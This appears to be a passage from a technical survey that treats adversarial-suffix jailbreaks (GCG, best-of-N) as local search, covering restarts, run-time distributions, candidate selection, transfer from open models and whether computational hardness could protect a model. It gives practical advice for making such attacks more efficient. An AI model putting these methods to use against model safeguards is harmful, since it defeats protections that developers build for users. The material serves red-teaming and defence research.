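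Hiding the score makes this kind of search much less efficient, but not impossible. In 2026, researchers showed that an automated search using only "flagged" or "not flagged" responses could succeed against deployed classifiers.

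## Restarts and how long a search takes

When a run stops improving, the searcher can continue it or restart, either from a new starting point or from the same one with new random choices. Restarts make some searches a hundred times faster and slow others down, depending on how the chance of success changes during a run.

### The run-time distribution

Two runs of a randomised search on the same problem rarely take the same number of steps. If $X$ is the step at which a run first succeeds, the run-time distribution gives the probability of success by each step $t$:

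$$F(t)=\Pr(X\le t).$$

Hoos and Stützle (1999), in *Towards a Characterisation of the Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, measured such distributions for WalkSAT. They ran it up to 1,000 times on a single formula, without restarts and with a very high limit on flips, and recorded the share of runs that had succeeded by each flip. They studied each formula separately because formulas differ enormously in difficulty, and pooling them would mix those differences with the luck of individual runs.

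The decision to restart depends on the chance that a run succeeds at its next step, given that it has failed so far:

$$h(t)=\frac{F(t)-F(t-1)}{1-F(t-1)}.$$

If this chance is a constant $h$, then $F(t)=1-(1-h)^t$, which is an exponential curve. Past failures then don't affect the chance of success at the next step. Ten runs of 50 steps are as likely to succeed as one run of 500, so restarts make no difference. If $h(t)$ falls over time, restarts help because a new run has a better chance than an old one. If it rises, restarts hurt because they discard progress.

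### Short runs against long ones

Suppose that a searcher restarts after every $c$ steps until a run succeeds. The average number of steps per success is

$$C(c)=\frac{1}{F(c)}\sum_{t=0}^{c-1}\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{c}{F(c)},$$

where the sum is the average length of a run, allowing for runs that succeed early and stop.

Suppose 500-step runs succeed 44% of the time and 50-step runs succeed 10% of the time. A success then takes an average of at most 500/0.44, or about 1,136 steps, with the long runs, and at most 50/0.10, or 500 steps, with the short ones. The true averages are lower because some runs stop early, but the short runs still need fewer steps per success. Only 10% of the long runs can have succeeded by step 50, so even if all the other successful runs finished right after that, the long runs would average about 676 steps per success.

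With a fixed budget of 500 steps, ten short runs of 50 steps each would succeed at least once 65% of the time, compared with 44% for one long run. The two options break even if each short run succeeds 5.6% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if every step had the same chance of success. If each short run succeeded only 2% of the time, ten of them would succeed at least once 18% of the time, and continuing the long run would be better.

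Lorenz (2017) points out in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* that restarts help whenever the mean run time is more than twice the median. Half of all runs finish by the median, so restarting there takes at most twice the median per success, on average. Restarts can also help in other cases, and Lorenz gives an exact condition. Doubling the length of every run doesn't change whether restarts help, because only the shape of the distribution matters.

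Restarts make no difference if run times follow an exponential distribution, and they hurt if the distribution is uniform, meaning that success is equally likely to come at any time up to some limit. If run times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, some cutoff always helps in theory. But Lorenz finds the gain marginal until the standard deviation of the run time's natural logarithm reaches about 0.8, at which point roughly a third of runs differ from the median by a factor of more than 2.2.

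### Choosing a cutoff

In real runs, the chance that a search succeeds on its next step often rises at first and then falls. A local search starts from a poor candidate, and success is almost impossible until it has improved that candidate. Later, some runs are stuck, so the longer a run has failed, the more likely it is to be stuck.

Suppose that no run can succeed in its first 20 steps. After that, half of all runs have a 1% chance of succeeding at each step, and the other half can never succeed.

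| Restart after | Average steps per success |
|---|---|
| 21 steps | 4,200 |
| 30 steps | 623 |
| 100 steps | 317 |
| 500 steps | 624 |
| 5,000 steps | 5,120 |
| Never | infinite |

The best restart cutoff is about 100 steps, but with any cutoff from 30 to 500 the search takes at most twice as long. Below 30 or above 500, search time rises steeply.

The searcher usually doesn't know the distribution and so can't calculate the best cutoff. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that works without this knowledge. The run lengths, in multiples of some basic unit, are

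$$1,1,2,1,1,2,4,1,1,2,1,1,2,4,8,\dots$$

The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight units in total. Whatever the best cutoff is, the schedule spends a fair share of its time on runs of about that length. Luby and colleagues proved that the schedule's expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. Lorenz considers that factor too large to ignore in practice if the searcher has some information about the distribution.

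The best cutoff can also differ from problem to problem, for example between the easy and hard requests in a benchmark. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives methods for choosing one schedule for a whole set of problems, including methods that learn it from past runs.

### WalkSAT has almost no memory

Hoos and Stützle found that WalkSAT's run times on hard random formulas were close to exponentially distributed. They tested satisfiable formulas with 50, 100 and 200 variables, near the point where half of all random formulas have a solution, and used a noise setting close to the best one. WalkSAT took a median of 132 flips to solve the easiest 100-variable formula, 1,433 for a typical one and 61,082 for the hardest. An exponential curve fitted the run times well for the hardest formula but badly for the easiest.

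Only 10% of the formulas with 100 variables and 26% of those with 200 passed a strict statistical test of the exponential fit. But almost all the hardest ones passed, and on easier formulas the later part of the curve was still close to exponential. Hoos and Stützle attribute the mismatch to the initial descent, which takes up a larger part of a short run.

It therefore hardly mattered when WalkSAT restarted, unless it restarted so early that many runs had not finished their descent. A near-exponential distribution also makes the search easy to split among computers, since ten machines each running for a tenth of the time succeed about as often as one machine running for the whole time.

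Restarts helped when the noise was set too low. The chance of success then fell as a run went on, presumably because more runs got stuck. On one hard formula, Hoos and Stützle ran a WalkSAT variant called Novelty with too little noise and restarted it after a well-chosen number of flips (the cutoff). This did better than Novelty with the best noise setting and any cutoff, but its performance was very sensitive to the cutoff. So noise and restarts can partly replace each other in helping a search escape dead ends.

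Drawing candidates at random also produces an exponential distribution of search times. Hoos and Stützle suggest that a good local search may amount to random sampling from a much smaller space. For the hardest 100-variable formula, the median of 61,082 flips corresponds to a chance of about one in 88,000 per flip of finding a solution, compared with an average of about one in 10^25 for a random assignment. On this view, the landscape guides the search into a region where solutions are vastly more common, and the search then finds one by chance.

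Later studies of local search found longer tails. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) describes the run times of another SAT program with log-normal and related curves instead of a plain exponential. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) added randomly chosen clauses that follow logically from the original formula, which leaves the solutions unchanged but alters the scores of other assignments. The average number of flips depended on which clauses were added, and a few sets made the search extremely slow. They prove that restarts help with long-tailed distributions like this one. Their result is compatible with the earlier measurements because it describes variation between versions of a formula, while Hoos and Stützle measured repeated runs on a single version.

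### Heavy tails in backtracking search

Restarts bring the largest gains in backtracking search, which sets variables one at a time and undoes its latest choices when it reaches a contradiction. Unlike local search, it eventually covers every possibility, but a bad early choice can make it explore an enormous set of assignments that contains no solution.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) let backtracking search programs break ties at random and ran them 10,000 times on the same problem. One problem was to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were still unfinished after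 a million.

Gomes and colleagues describe these run times with heavy-tailed distributions, for which

$$\Pr(X>x)\approx C\,x^{-\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2,$$

when $x$ is large. The variance of such a distribution is infinite, and so is the mean if $\alpha$ is 1 or less. On the grid problem, the average over the runs so far never settled down, because every so often an extremely long run pushed it up again.

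Restarts remove the tail of very long runs. In the timetabling example, restarting after every 1,000 backtracks means that a success takes at most 1,250 backtracks on average. Without restarts, the unfinished 5% of runs alone add at least 50,000 to the average. In tests on planning, scheduling and circuit design problems, Gomes and colleagues measured speedups of up to a hundredfold.

These results provide little evidence about suffix search, because it can replace a bad early token at any time without first trying every suffix that contains that token. Hoos and Stützle looked for heavy tails in their local searches and found none.

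### What suffix searches reveal about their run times

Nobody appears to have published the run-time distribution of GCG on a single request. The nearest evidence comes from Nurlanov and colleagues, who report the average and standard deviation of the number of steps their gradient-free search takes to find the first working suffix.

| Model | Average steps | Standard deviation | Requests broken |
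|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 22 | 19 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61 | 46 | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 173 | 145 | 90.2% |

If every step had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of steps needed would be about equal to the average. It is somewhat smaller on all four models, which fits a short initial descent followed by a roughly constant chance. A sharp fall in the chance during each run, or large differences between requests, would push the standard deviation above the average.

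However, the searches had a limit of 400 to 600 steps, so these figures exclude longer runs. With this limit included, the Llama-2 results match a constant chance of success at each step surprisingly well. If all runs stopped at 600 steps, a constant chance that gave an average of 173 steps among successful runs would also give a standard deviation of about 144 steps and a success rate of 94%.

The Llama-3 results don't fit a constant chance of success at each step. With an average of 61 steps, that would leave far fewer than 1% of runs unsuccessful after 400 steps, but about 7% of requests remained unbroken. Either some runs got stuck, in which case restarts would help, or a few requests were much harder than the rest, in which case restarts might not help. Repeated runs on the same request would distinguish these explanations. A hundred GCG runs on one request would take about 17 hours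 at the ten minutes per run measured on Llama-2-7B.

### Ten short runs against one long one

The most direct evidence on how to divide a budget of search steps comes from *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026), which searched for universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat using 20 requests and evaluated them on 200 others. The usual method made one run of 500 steps, with 128 candidates per step. The alternative divided 500 steps among several runs. It made ten runs of 30 steps from the same initial suffix with different random choices, then picked four of the ten results and continued each for 50 steps. The program then chose one suffix from all 14 results.

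With GCG, the success rate on the model used for the search rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Each figure is the share of test requests on which the chosen suffix worked, averaged over three repetitions. The formula for how much search each success takes doesn't apply here, because it needs the probability that a run succeeds, which these figures don't measure.

The experiment also changed how the program chose among suffixes. Normally it would pick the one with the lowest average loss over the 20 requests, but that average can keep falling because of requests that already succeed, without any improvement on the hard ones. The new rule therefore first discards suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests, then ranks the rest by a mixture of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half.

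Two intermediate versions used ten short runs but applied the new rule only once. One used it to pick the four runs to continue, and the other used it to choose the final suffix. Each made the other choice by the ordinary average loss. Xiao and colleagues tested all the versions with GCG and two methods derived from it, I-GCG and GJO. The table gives success rates on Llama-2 in percent.

| Method | One long run | Short runs, new rule for continuing only | Short runs, new rule for final choice only | Short runs, new rule for both |
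|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7 | 55.0 | 65.2 | 78.7 |
| I-GCG | 29.8 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| GJO | 64.3 | 76.8 | 62.8 | 82.7 |

No version combined short runs with the ordinary loss for both choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. For GCG, 11.3 of the 35 points come from breadth together with the new rule for continuing. Using the new rule for the final choice as well adds the other 23.7.

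If the two uses of the new rule contribute independently, we can roughly estimate the missing version's score. For GCG, the estimate is 55.0 + 65.2 − 78.7, or 41.5%, slightly below the single long run. The same sum gives 42.0% for I-GCG, well above its long run, and 56.9% for GJO, well below its long run. The contributions may not be independent, and some of these figures varied by several points between repetitions. Still, the results don't show that short runs help much without a better way to choose among them.

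The short runs are still needed, since a good selection rule needs different suffixes to choose from. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps, and measured success on seven models that the search hadn't used. Several starts generally did better than one, and ten was often the best number, but adding more didn't always help. More starts leave fewer steps for continuing the promising runs.

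The new method also took 195 minutes, compared with 471 for GCG. The paper attributes the difference to the move from depth to breadth, but both methods make 500 updates with the same number of candidates, so this change alone can't explain it. The timing may reflect differences in the implementation.

On a second model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the reported gains ranged from one point with GJO to 55 points with I-GCG. These gains deserve less weight because their standard deviations are placeholders, according to a caption in the paper.

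### Candidates from different moments of a run

A single run can also supply varied candidates, which helps because a low loss doesn't guarantee compliance. Nurlanov and colleagues compared ways of choosing 100 candidates from about 614,000 that a search had scored. Strategies that favoured the lowest losses reached a success rate of about 78%. A mixed strategy reached 86% by combining 50 candidates with the lowest losses and 50 others that were each the best from a randomly chosen step.

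The candidates with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies from the same local minimum, so they often succeed or fail together. If two suffixes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Candidates from earlier steps have higher losses but differ more from each other.

The gain is plausible but based on few cases. The success rates in the main results are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. A gain of eight percentage points would then be about three requests.

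### Independent attempts and the trap model

At the opposite extreme from a long run, every attempt is independent. In best-of-N, an attacker randomly alters the original prompt, samples an answer, and starts again from the same original without using the results of earlier attempts. For any one prompt, the chance of success is the same on every attempt, so the run-time distribution is exponential by construction.

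Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a model for how often such attempts succeed. It borrows from the physics of glassy materials, where particles escape from traps of random depth. The probability that an answer to prompt $b$ is unsafe after random change $a$ is

$$p_{b,a}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

The barrier $\alpha_b$ applies to every version of the prompt, and $\eta_{b,a}$ is an additional barrier that depends on the particular change. This additional barrier follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta_b$, so it is small for most changes when the rate is high. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. With $\alpha_b=2$ and $\eta_{b,a}=1$, the probability is about 5% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 0.5.

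Five parameters describe a model's resistance to a given kind of change: the average and spread of $\alpha_b$ across prompts, the average and spread of $\log\beta_b$, and the correlation between the two. Ignoring the cap at 1, the average chance per attempt on one prompt at temperature 1 is

$$q_b=e^{-\alpha_b}\,\frac{\beta_b}{1+\beta_b},$$

and the share of prompts that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-q_b)^N$ over all prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a prompt with average values of $\alpha_b$ and $\log\beta_b$ has a chance of about 4.7% per attempt.

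Biroli tested this on 400 harmful prompts. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each gave 300 answers to each of 100 randomly changed versions of every prompt. Biroli fitted the formula's five parameters to these answers and used them to predict a separate run with 10,000 versions per prompt and one answer to each. Beyond the first 100 attempts, the predicted share of prompts still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A rival formula, fitted to the same range, was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger.

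In the main experiments, Biroli changed the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Biroli also tried changes an ordinary user could make, such as scrambled letters and random capitals, on 100 prompts. The same kind of formula fitted well, though with different parameter values.

The judge is a weaker point. In a blind human check of answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, only 14% of those the main automated judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter judge had flagged. The extrapolation worked equally well with the stricter judge's labels, so the shape of the curve seems sound, but the fitted barriers mostly describe how hard it is to get an answer that a particular judge will flag.

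### Why a mixture of prompts can look like a power law

Earlier studies of best-of-N reported a power law in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same factor. For a single prompt, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-q_b)^N$, where $q_b$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially, not as a power law. The apparent power law comes from averaging over prompts of different difficulty.

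Take 15 prompts. Eight have a 10% chance of success per attempt, four have 1%, two have 0.1%, and one has 0.01%.

| Attempts per prompt | Expected share of prompts still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0003% |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase leaves roughly 40% of the remaining prompts unbroken, so the curve could easily be mistaken for a power law. The search breaks the easy prompts quickly, so the average chance of success on the remaining ones keeps dropping. By 10,000 attempts only the hardest prompt is likely to be left, and the curve then falls exponentially.

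Biroli found both departures from a power law in real data. On a log-log plot, the slope of the failure curve steepened from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of settling at a fixed value. The curve later became exponential, and it did so sooner when Biroli used smaller random subsets of the prompts, as expected if the change depends on the hardest prompt in the set. Extending a power law from the first 100 attempts would therefore have overestimated how many prompts survive 10,000.

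Biroli says that the trap model doesn't describe iterative attacks such as GCG. A GCG candidate's chance of success depends on how far the run has come, and the formula for $p_{b,a}$ doesn't account for that progress.

The effect of averaging doesn't depend on the trap model. A success curve for separate GCG searches over a benchmark also mixes easy and hard requests, so it can rise quickly and then flatten even if each request's chance of success per step stays constant. Restarts would gain nothing in that case, but they would help if the curve flattened because runs got stuck.

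## Which landscapes defeat local search

Restarts, noise and good shortlists help only if the landscape has some route to a solution. A landscape can block a search in four ways, each with an exact definition. Let $X$ be the set of candidates the search may try, $S$ the set of those that work, and $\delta$ the solution density, the share of $X$ in $S$.

| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| No solutions | $S$ is empty |
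| Unmarked solutions | Whatever scores the search has seen, its next new candidate works with a probability of about $\delta$, so a success takes about $1/\delta$ tries |
| Isolated clusters | For some distances $\nu_1<\nu_2$, any two solutions are either at most $\nu_1$ or at least $\nu_2$ changes apart, and pairs of both kinds exist |
| Misleading scores | At the distances where searches start, candidates further from the nearest solution have better scores on average |

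An attacker can choose the neighbourhood, the score and even the model to search on, but can't change which suffixes work on a given model. A condition that defeats local search therefore protects a model only if it holds for every choice the attacker could make.

### No solutions, or no signs of them

Tight limits on what an attacker may change can leave a landscape without solutions. For example, almost none of Fort's random target strings has a solution when the attacker can adjust fewer tokens than the target contains.

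Showing that $S$ is empty for a particular model and request is much harder, because it requires ruling out every suffix without trying them all. For classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to a given input alters the label. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that such proofs don't cover larger changes, which could still fool the classifiers.

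Solutions can be unmarked, meaning that they exist but nothing guides the search to them. The hypothetical model that outputs a SHA-256 hash is an example, as far as anyone knows. The protection this gives depends on the density of solutions among the possible suffixes. At the speed measured for GCG on Llama-2-7B, a thousand machines could score 10^12 suffixes in about four weeks, so a density of 10^-12 would not be low enough to protect the model. At 10^-20, the same machines would need about seven million years.

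### Isolated clusters and the overlap gap

Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, defines clustering for all candidates whose scores are close to the best possible, not only for perfect solutions. Let $L$ be the score, $c^*$ the best score, $\mu$ the allowed shortfall and $\rho$ the distance between two candidates. A problem has the overlap gap property if

$$L(\sigma),\,L(\tau)\le c^*+\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho(\sigma,\tau)\le\nu_1 \ \text{ or }\ \rho(\sigma,\tau)\ge\nu_2$$

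for every pair of candidates $\sigma$ and $\tau$. The property is of interest only if some near-optimal pairs really are far apart.

A gap of this kind doesn't necessarily make search difficult. If we drop the clause requiring at least one true variable from the earlier formula with 20 variables and 380 implications, it has two solutions, all true and all false, and every other assignment violates at least 19 clauses. With $\mu=18$, any two near-optimal assignments are either identical or 20 flips apart. Yet steepest descent reaches a solution from any start in at most ten flips, because it can reach either cluster and never has to cross between them.

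Gamarnik's argument therefore uses a whole sequence of problems. The sequence begins with one random problem and changes it a little at a time until it has become an independent one. The argument requires the gap to hold between solutions of different problems in the sequence, and every near-optimal solution of the last problem to be at least $\nu_2$ from every near-optimal solution of the first. (The two-solution formula can fail this test. If the pattern of the solutions shifts by one variable at a time, their distances from the original solutions take every value in between.)

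Suppose that $\nu_1=2$ and $\nu_2=10$, and that an algorithm's answers to consecutive problems differ in at most three positions. If the algorithm solved every problem, the distance between its first answer and its current one would start at 0 and end at 10 or more. At some point the distance would have to jump from 2 or less to 10 or more. That takes at least eight changes at once, but the algorithm makes at most three, so it must fail on at least one problem in the sequence. The same argument rules out any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes by less than $\nu_2-\nu_1$ when its input changes slightly.

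The property often appears where known algorithms stop working. In random formulas whose clauses have $K$ parts, solutions exist up to a density of about $2^K\ln 2$ clauses per variable when $K$ is large. Gamarnik (2025) reports in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* that the best known algorithms succeed only up to a density lower by a factor of nearly $K/\ln K$, which is roughly where most solutions split into distant clusters.

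But in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, Li and Schramm (2024) found that the problem of computing the shortest path between two points of a network, which undergraduates learn to solve, has this property. They studied random networks with just enough links to be connected. Any two nearly shortest paths in such a network share either all their links or hardly any. If they shared half, the other halves would form a short loop near one end, and these networks have few short loops. A standard algorithm still finds the shortest path quickly by exploring outwards from the start, first to all points one link away, then two, and so on.

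This doesn't contradict Gamarnik's argument, which rules out only stable algorithms that almost never fail. An algorithm with a 1% failure rate will fail on about ten problems in a sequence of 1,000, and the argument requires only one failure. Li and Schramm give a fairly stable method that finds the paths with probability close to 1. They add that a follow-up two months later extended the argument, for some problems, to algorithms that succeed only a constant fraction of the time.

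The k-XOR problem was an exception known before shortest path. Each of its clauses requires either an odd or an even number of its $k$ variables to be true. The problem also has the overlap gap property, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, solves it. Researchers had mostly attributed this to the problem's unusual algebraic structure.

A search can also succeed when nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning far from any other solution. Gamarnik describes one such problem, the symmetric binary perceptron. Algorithms designed for a closely related problem find solutions when there are few constraints, and he expects them to work here too, by finding the rare solutions that are not isolated.

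The stability argument is weak for suffix search, even if working suffixes form distant clusters. GCG probably isn't stable, since a tiny change to the model can change which of 512 candidates has the lowest loss, and the run then takes a different path. An attacker also doesn't need a method that almost never fails, because one that works on a tenth of its runs is enough.

### Scores that lead away from the solution

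A misleading score is a more direct obstacle. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, wanted test formulas that were certain to have a solution but hard to solve. The obvious method is to pick a hidden assignment and generate random clauses, rejecting any that the assignment violates. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore had noted in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004) that this makes formulas much too easy for WalkSAT. Three variables can form eight different clauses, depending on which are negated. The hidden assignment satisfies seven of these, and 4/7 of the literals (variables or their negations) in those seven agree with it, so the clauses guide the search towards the solution.

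Jia and colleagues cancelled this pull by changing how often each kind of clause appears. If the hidden assignment makes $t$ parts of a clause true, they weight the clause by $q^t$, where $q$ is at most 1. A small $q$ gives more weight to clauses that the hidden assignment only just satisfies, in which most parts disagree with it. At $q=0.618$, half of all parts agree with the assignment, and at $q=0.3$, only 42% do.

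Consider an assignment that gives a share $\alpha$ of the variables their hidden values. Their analysis implies that it violates a random clause with probability

$$\frac{\bigl(q(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr)^3-\alpha^3}{(1+q)^3-1}.$$

The table gives this probability in percent.

| Variables with their hidden value | $q=1$ | $q=0.618$ | $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
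| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random start has about half the variables right. With $q=1$, the score improves from there towards the solution. With $q=0.3$, it gets worse towards the solution until about 61% of the variables are right, and it improves in the opposite direction. In such a formula with 200 variables and 1,100 clauses, a random assignment violates about 138 clauses, while the assignment opposite to the solution in every variable violates only about 25.

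Jia and colleagues ran WalkSAT on formulas with 200 variables, allowing up to 10,000 tries of 10,000 flips each. For the three smallest values of $q$, the median run used every allowed flip once the formulas had enough clauses. With $q=0.4$, that happened at around five clauses per variable. Formulas with fewer clauses were easy, apparently because they had other solutions in the direction the score led. The score is deceptive only when those other solutions are gone. The deceptive formulas were only somewhat harder for zChaff, a systematic search program, than ordinary random formulas with the same number of clauses per variable.

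### What the attacker can change

The next table compares three changes of method under each condition. "Another model" means that the attacker searches on a different model and then tries the results on the target.

| Condition | New neighbourhood | New score | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solutions | No help | No help | No help |
| Unmarked solutions | No help | Helps if the new score contains signs | Helps if the models share solutions |
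| Isolated clusters | Helps if moves can cross the gap | May lower the barriers | Can supply a start inside a cluster |
| Misleading scores | Can add a way out | Can reverse the direction | Helps if the models share solutions |

The top row assumes a fixed set of candidates. Solutions may appear if the attacker can also lengthen the suffix or change other parts of the prompt. A limit on the attacker protects a model only if the attacker can't bypass it, and chat interfaces usually accept messages much longer than 20 tokens.

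Changing the neighbourhood can overcome a misleading score. In the original formula with 20 variables, which includes the clause requiring a true variable, a search stuck at the all-false assignment faces a high barrier. If the search may also flip every variable at once, it can reach the solution in one move.

The trick that makes a deceptive formula mislead the search also leaves a pattern in the clauses that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the attacker adds half a point to the score, which the search minimizes, for every true part of every clause. With $q=0.3$ and 1,100 clauses, a random assignment now scores about 963 on average, the opposite of the solution about 976, and the solution about 699. From a random start, the average score now improves all the way to the solution, though these averages don't guarantee that a search would get there. To choose such a change, the attacker has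 to know or guess how the formula was made. A developer who trained a similar trap into a model would face attackers who try several losses to find one that the trap doesn't affect.

Whether local search gets any guidance toward a solution can also depend on the score. A score that records only whether a suffix works is flat across nearly the whole landscape, while the target loss on the same model still shows which suffixes are closer to working.

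Searching on another model avoids the target's landscape. Suppose only one suffix in 10^50 works on the target and nothing in its landscape points to those that do, but 1% of the suffixes found on an open model also work on the target. If these successes are independent, 100 suffixes from the open model have a 63% chance of including at least one that works on the target. Real transfer rates vary widely, as Zou and colleagues found with GPT-4 and Claude 2.

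Isolated clusters and misleading scores therefore offer little lasting protection, though they can make an attack take more computation. A lack of solutions protects a model as long as the attacker is confined to the candidates in question. Unmarked solutions protect it only if they are rare, no available score contains signs of them, and no other model shares them. Cryptographers design functions whose solutions are rare and leave no signs in any available score, which raises the question of whether a model could be given the same properties.

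### Whether computational hardness could protect a model

An engineer can build a network that evaluates a logic formula on its input, so a method that could find an input with a chosen effect on any network could also solve any SAT problem. The general task is therefore NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means in a running time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, and whether P equals NP is still an open question.

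NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, no quick method solves every SAT problem, but most individual problems could still be easy. Gamarnik gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Unless P equals NP, no quick algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the largest size on every network. On a random network where half of all pairs are linked, a simple algorithm from 1976 finds a group about half as large as the largest. Llama-2 is one model, and thousands of successful searches for adversarial suffixes have shown that it isn't a worst case.

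Until October 2026, many researchers also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version with three-part clauses, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

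$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for a formula with $m$ clauses. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so no constant $c$ works. In Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model reached the same conclusion independently, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler refutation that appeared a month later.

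The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) doesn't make suffixes easier to find. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. Translating a suffix problem into a formula wouldn't help either. A direct translation would need at least one variable for each of the roughly 10^12 operations in one pass of the model, but a 20-token suffix holds only about 300 bits. Trying all 2^300 suffixes would be faster than running a barely subexponential algorithm on a trillion variables.

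The refutation also does not settle whether P equals NP. *Computational Complexity* explains that the new algorithm does not improve results for some other famous NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even if true, the refuted hypothesis would not have protected a model, since it too was about the hardest formulas.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones. Garg and colleagues showed that a classifier can use such problems for protection. They start with an ordinary classifier that an attacker can fool through small changes, and wrap it as follows:

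1. For each genuine input, the source generates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
2. The source signs the input and attaches the signature and the public key. It encodes the public key so that small changes can't turn it into another key.
3. The classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier gives its usual label, and otherwise it rejects the input.

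An attacker who alters the input needs a new matching signature, which they can't feasibly produce without the secret key. Replacing the public key with their own would get around this, but the encoding makes that require more changes than the attacker is allowed. Fooling inputs still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every signature. Local search gets no guidance toward them, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as any other wrong one.

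The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The short signatures need an especially strong kind. The proof also assumes that genuine inputs arrive signed, that the attacker can change only a limited part of each, and that the classifier can reject an input. Garg and colleagues have a second construction that always gives a label, but it works only for a specially designed task. They also prove that a classifier can be much safer against attackers with limited computing power than against unlimited ones only if NP contains problems that are hard on average. This kind of protection is therefore impossible if P equals NP.

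A chatbot doesn't meet these assumptions. The user writes the whole message, so there is no signed original that an attacker has to alter. If users signed their own messages, an attacker could sign the suffix too. Signatures could help against prompt injection if the system followed only instructions with a valid signature. But an ordinary program would have to enforce that rule, because a suffix could still override a model's tendency to ignore unsigned text.

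Garg and colleagues claim only that protected tasks exist and leave open whether the approach could work for practical ones such as recognising images. But they also cite a result that an attacker can quickly find fooling inputs with relatively few changes if the parts of an input are statistically independent and distance is the number of parts changed. Words in ordinary text aren't independent, so this result doesn't settle the matter for language models.

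### The model still has to work for everyone else

To hide working suffixes from local search, a developer could try to make the model's response to a harmful request behave like a hash, so that changing any token gives an unrelated loss. The model can't respond to all text that way, because users make typos, rephrase their questions and add greetings, and they expect roughly the same answer each time. For ordinary requests, texts that differ in one token must nearly always get similar responses, which makes the landscape smooth.

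The developer could limit the hash-like behaviour to harmful requests, but some part of the system would first have to recognise them. That part must classify similar texts similarly, or it would refuse harmless requests because of typing errors. Its classifications therefore probably depend on scores that change gradually, and an attacker who can compute or estimate those scores can search for a suffix that makes a harmful request look harmless.

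This is a tendency rather than a proof, because a model has to respond smoothly only to text that people actually send. Its responses could change abruptly across long strings of unrelated tokens, or it could refuse all such strings, and few users would notice. Refusing them all would still block some honest requests, because people sometimes paste in code, serial numbers or garbled text from a scanned page. The attacker could also still search among suffixes made of ordinary words, where the model has to respond smoothly.

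## Defences read as changes to the landscape

A chatbot has to tolerate typing errors, so it can't behave like a hash, and practical defences change its landscape only partly. Some remove working suffixes or limit which suffixes an attacker can submit. Others make the score less informative or lead the search towards suffixes that don't work. Many do well against the attacks their designers had in mind, but adaptive evaluation, in which attackers know the defence and adjust to it, is a harder test.

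### A guarantee that covers every short suffix

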